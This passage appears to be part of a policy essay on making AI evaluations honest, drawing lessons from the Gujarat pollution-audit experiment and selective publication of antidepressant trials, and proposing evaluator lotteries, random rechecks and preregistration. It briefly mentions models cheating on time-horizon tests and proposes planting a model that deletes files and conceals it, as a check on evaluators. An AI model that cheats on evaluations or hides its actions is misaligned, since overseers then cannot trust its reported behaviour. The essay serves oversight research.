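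Part of the gap may have a more innocent explanation, since plants knew when the auditor was coming and could have run their filters harder that day. But this is unlikely to have put so many readings in the same narrow band, and plants under the new system also knew the audit date.

The table covers all the air and water pollutants in the main comparison. The percentages follow from the regression estimates that Duflo and colleagues report.

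| | Auditors' readings within the limit | Repeat readings within the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23.4 percentage points, or 81%. Some auditors still falsely reported compliance, even though they knew that somebody might repeat their readings.

In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at plants where the researchers had assigned and paid them than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come simply from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. An AI evaluator may also report differently under different terms, which is a reason to be careful about using its reputation to judge its independence.

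Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, plants under the new system emitted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the others. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the estimate for air was too small to distinguish from zero. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of the result. When Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme readings, the estimated reduction shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

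The share of readings within the limit barely rose, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts and many still exceeded the limit. An accurate report put these plants at the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator sent closure notices or cut off utilities in over 70% of its actions against plants at more than ten times the limit, and in under 10% of those against plants just above it. Honest AI evaluations might change developers' behaviour much less if bad results carry no comparable penalty.

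### Four changes tested as one

Every plant under the new system got all four measures, so the experiment can't show which of them made auditors more honest. Testing every combination would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too small for useful estimates.

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the reform depended on one another. If the regulator had raised the fee without checking the work, auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings. If it had checked the readings but let plants choose their auditors, a lenient auditor would still have attracted more customers. If it had assigned auditors at the old fee, they couldn't have afforded to measure pollution. These arguments are plausible, but the experiment didn't test each part separately.

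There is weaker evidence about two parts of the new system, bonuses for accuracy and rechecking. When the bonuses began in the second year, reported pollution jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at plants under the new system, with no such jump at the comparison plants. This suggests the bonuses helped, although the estimate depends on assumptions about how pollution would otherwise have changed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors reported more accurately at old-system plants after someone had rechecked their work.

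No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or central payment, the two measures on which the assessment fund and federal clearinghouse proposed for AI mainly rely. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), which applies the Gujarat experiment to AI audits, attributes the greater accuracy to payment from a common pool, but the experiment doesn't support so specific a conclusion. A fund that paid evaluators but never checked their work would copy only part of what succeeded in Gujarat.

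The experiment also lasted just two years. Over a longer period, plants might have found ways to bribe the colleges. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate the costs at $1,300 per plant and the benefits at $7,300, but say these figures depend on strong assumptions.

### How 51% became 94%

A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the drug regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), every trial it intends to use in its application. It specifies in advance the main outcome and how it will analyse the data. After the trial, it submits the results and the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians analyse themselves. The company can still report the trial differently in a medical journal, but the FDA keeps the original plan and result on file.

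*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's files with the published journal articles. It covered 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive, 24 negative and 12 questionable, meaning neither positive nor clearly negative.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Not published |
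|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| All | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read only the journals would have seen a much better record than the FDA did. In the FDA's files, 38 of 74 trials were positive, or 51%. That share rose in two steps:

1. Journals contained no paper on 23 of the trials, all but one of them negative or questionable. That left 51 trials, of which 37 were truly positive, or 73%.
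2. Of the 14 negative or questionable trials that did reach print, 11 appeared as positive. The total therefore rose from 37 to 48 of 51, or 94%.

Counted in this order, missing papers added about 21 percentage points and favourable rewriting about 22. If the rewriting is counted first, it raises the share from 51% to 66% (49 of 74), and the missing papers add the other 28 points. Both practices made a large difference in either order, so publishing every trial would not have been enough to correct the record.

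In all 11 cases, the drug had failed to produce a statistically significant benefit on the main outcome chosen in advance, and the paper emphasized a different, positive result. Nine papers left out the failed outcome, and two gave it a minor place. Readers couldn't have noticed this from the papers alone, because each looked like an ordinary report of a successful trial.

Turner and colleagues combined all the trials and found that the drugs did work better than a placebo, but that the journals had exaggerated the benefit by about a third. On a standard scale where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one, the average effect was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals.

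The study can't establish whether trials went unpublished because companies didn't submit papers, journals rejected them, or both. Turner and colleagues left out articles that covered several trials together, so some of the 23 "unpublished" trials probably did appear in some form. Others might have had flaws that justified not publishing them. Turner and colleagues reply that well-funded companies ran the trials to international guidelines, and that patients who took risks to participate deserve a public reason when results aren't published. Giving a public reason would suit AI evaluations too, since a developer can often explain why it withheld a result without publishing the sensitive details.

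### Whether registration has helped

Medical journals and legislators tightened the rules on reporting trials in the years around the first study. In 2004 an international committee of journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance. A 2007 US law required public registration for many trials and required basic results to be posted in a public database.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. The journals accurately reported all 15 positive trials and 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%), compared with 4 of 37 negative trials (11%) for the older drugs. (The 2008 paper had 3 of 36, but the difference is too small to matter.) The journals exaggerated the newer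 drugs' benefit by 0.05 on the same scale, half the 0.10 for the older drugs.

The list of trials in the 2022 paper allows a rough test of whether registration helped get negative trials published. Eight of the 15 negative trials have an identifier from a public registry, and all eight were published. Only one of the seven trials without an identifier was published. Registration may not explain this difference, because five of the six unpublished trials tested a single drug, vilazodone, and a company that registers a trial may already be more willing to publish it.

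Registration also seems to have done less to prevent rewriting. Two of the eight registered trials appeared only in a joint paper, which used a different method than planned to deal with patients who dropped out. The paper opened with a positive combined result and gave the disappointing individual results several pages later.

The 2022 paper suggests that the new rules played a major part in the improvement, but lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have produced much of it anyway. Other researchers found a similar improvement among heart and diabetes drugs approved after the 2007 law. Enforcement has been weak throughout. More than $5 billion in fines had accrued under the law, but no one had collected them, and many journals that claimed to require registration still published trials registered late or not at all.

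### Assigning and paying AI evaluators

J-PAL, a research network that runs field experiments on poverty, thinks it reasonable to expect similar results from adapted versions of the Gujarat reforms in other audit markets. Duflo and colleagues believe every such market has the same conflict of interest, but caution that their findings may not apply to other sectors. AI evaluation differs from pollution auditing in ways that make each safeguard harder to copy.

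Random assignment requires a supply of interchangeable auditors. In Gujarat, 42 firms were doing much the same work in the first year of the experiment. Only a few dozen organisations evaluate AI, and they specialise, so random assignment could give a cybersecurity test to a biology specialist. There are also very few large developers to study. If a researcher put three of six developers under a new system, there would be only 20 ways to choose the three, so even if the system had no effect, a perfect result would occur by chance 1 time in 20.

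Randomising individual evaluations would be more practical. For each major release, a neutral body could draw an evaluator at random from a shortlist of qualified organisations, even if there were only two. Over several years and many releases, researchers could compare the reports of assigned evaluators with those of evaluators that developers had picked. Ideally, the same organisations would serve in both roles, as in Gujarat.

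Others have suggested less random versions. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) proposes giving access before release to a group of auditors the developer didn't select. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations -- AISIs?* (2024) predicts that having a public body appoint private auditors would reduce conflicts of interest, but also that the extra bureaucracy could cause delays and limit the supply of audits. Delay is a serious objection because evaluators often get two weeks' notice or less.

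Central payment is easier to copy, and donors already pay for METR's work. The size of the payment deserves as much attention as its source, because the old fee in Gujarat was too low to cover the measurements. An AI evaluator can similarly have too little time or computing power. If a fund paid for an evaluation that needed 20 days, it could refuse to endorse a report based on four days of work.

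Access is the bigger obstacle. The Gujarat regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit, yet roughly 30% of the plants in the experiment submitted none in a given year. An AI developer could accept an assigned evaluator and then provide a weak version of the model or withhold its chain of thought. An assignment scheme would therefore have to set the level of access in advance and keep it the same for whichever evaluator the lottery picked.

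To test public models, evaluators mainly need permission. Adan and colleagues note that researchers who probe models risk losing access or receiving legal threats. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes an open letter of March 2024 in which more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a "safe harbor". This would legally protect public-interest safety research, as cybersecurity testing is already protected. It would let outsiders repeat a published test without asking the developer first, though it wouldn't give them access to unreleased models.

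### Repeating a test that has no true value

The colleges in Gujarat could settle a dispute about a chimney by measuring it again, because there was a standard method and a legal limit. Many AI results have no such reference value. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR counted cheating. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect on safety. Two honest evaluators can therefore reach different conclusions. If their pay depended on agreement with a checker, they would have a reason to copy the checker's methods and avoid the unusual tests that might reveal something new.

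A second team could still check narrower questions by confirming that the log contains every run, rescoring a sample of transcripts, and rerunning the test with the same model and settings. For this, the developer would have to preserve the tested version for a few months. The team could work on the developer's computers to protect the model. Like the colleges, the team shouldn't compete for the developer's business, so a university or government institute would be a natural choice.

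If 20% of evaluations were checked at random, an evaluator that misreported three in a year would have a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of having at least one of them selected. An evaluator that stood to lose its accreditation would probably take that risk seriously. However, developers have made few promises to have evaluations checked. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework 25% for replication by third parties, because the developer offered to work with outsiders only where it thought this necessary and didn't commit to having any evaluation repeated.

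Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical proposal by the economist Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it. This check may suit AI better than factories. It is hard to arrange a known amount of pollution at a factory, but a research team could train a model to have a known fault, such as deleting a file in 3% of runs and concealing it. A neutral body could then secretly include this model among the ordinary ones that evaluators receive. If the fault appeared in the tester's notes but not in the final report, that would show that someone had removed it.

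Several organisations could each be given a model with a planted fault to see whether the fault reaches their report. This would provide the missing measurement of how often AI findings are left out of reports. The test would have to look like a normal assignment, because people who suspect they are being tested will report more carefully. The developer also couldn't run the test alone, since it would know which model had the planted fault and could make sure the fault was reported.

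### A register of AI tests

Turner and colleagues could count the missing trials because the FDA had a list of all of them. Nobody keeps a comparable public list of the tests that AI developers commission. Outsiders know about the unreleased NIST report mainly because dozens of people took part in the exercise. If a developer commissioned 74 private tests and 51 reports appeared, readers could not tell that 23 were missing.

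*AI Model Registries* (2024) suggests that governments could require developers, when they register a model, to release the results of any evaluations they conduct. This would help, but a developer that listed its tests only after seeing the results could leave out the embarrassing ones. To prevent this, developers would have to register each test before they know its result, as in drug trials.

Advance registration is still rare in AI. *Safety Under Scaffolding* calls it "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation", and *Reproducibility* (2025) says that AI research venues don't require it. Templates are starting to appear. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) proposes one in which researchers commit to the model version, its settings and the exact prompts, and disclose any pilot tests. A plan like this makes it much harder to swap the main outcome, as 11 of the antidepressant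 papers did.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* also borrows a rule from drug trials called intention-to-treat analysis. Researchers count every patient in their originally assigned group, even if they stop taking the drug. The equivalent for an AI agent is to count every run the tester started. In the invented case of the contractor whose supervisor dropped six runs, the main result would have to stay at 6 of 200.

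Evaluators could set up a register without waiting for a law. The twelve organisations in the AI Evaluator Forum could agree not to start a commissioned evaluation until they had recorded the developer, the question, the planned number of runs, the rule for discarding runs and the date the report was due. Sensitive details could stay sealed until the model's release or a fixed deadline. Even a bare list of numbered tests would show that a report was overdue, and once unsealed, the plan would help readers notice if the report's main question had changed. Members would have to insist together on an exception for the register in their non-disclosure agreements.

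Registration takes time, which matters when an evaluator has four days to test a model. According to *Reproducibility*, scientists who register their plans report more stress and longer projects, though they generally recommend the practice. A short standard form would limit the burden. Developers' own tests are harder to register, because a company may run thousands of automated ones and a register of them all would be unreadable. The register could cover only the tests that a company uses to decide on a release under its safety framework.

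Enforcement would also work differently. Medical journals could insist on registration because drug companies wanted to publish in them, but AI developers publish their own system cards and need no editor's approval. From 2028, an auditor in Illinois with access to a developer's records could compare the register with the system card. For outside researchers, the 2022 antidepressant study recommends Registered Reports, which more than 300 journals offer. Before a study begins, the journal reviews its question and method and provisionally decides whether to publish it. A fund for AI evaluations could use the same procedure, committing itself to publish each report before anyone knew whether the results would favor the developer.
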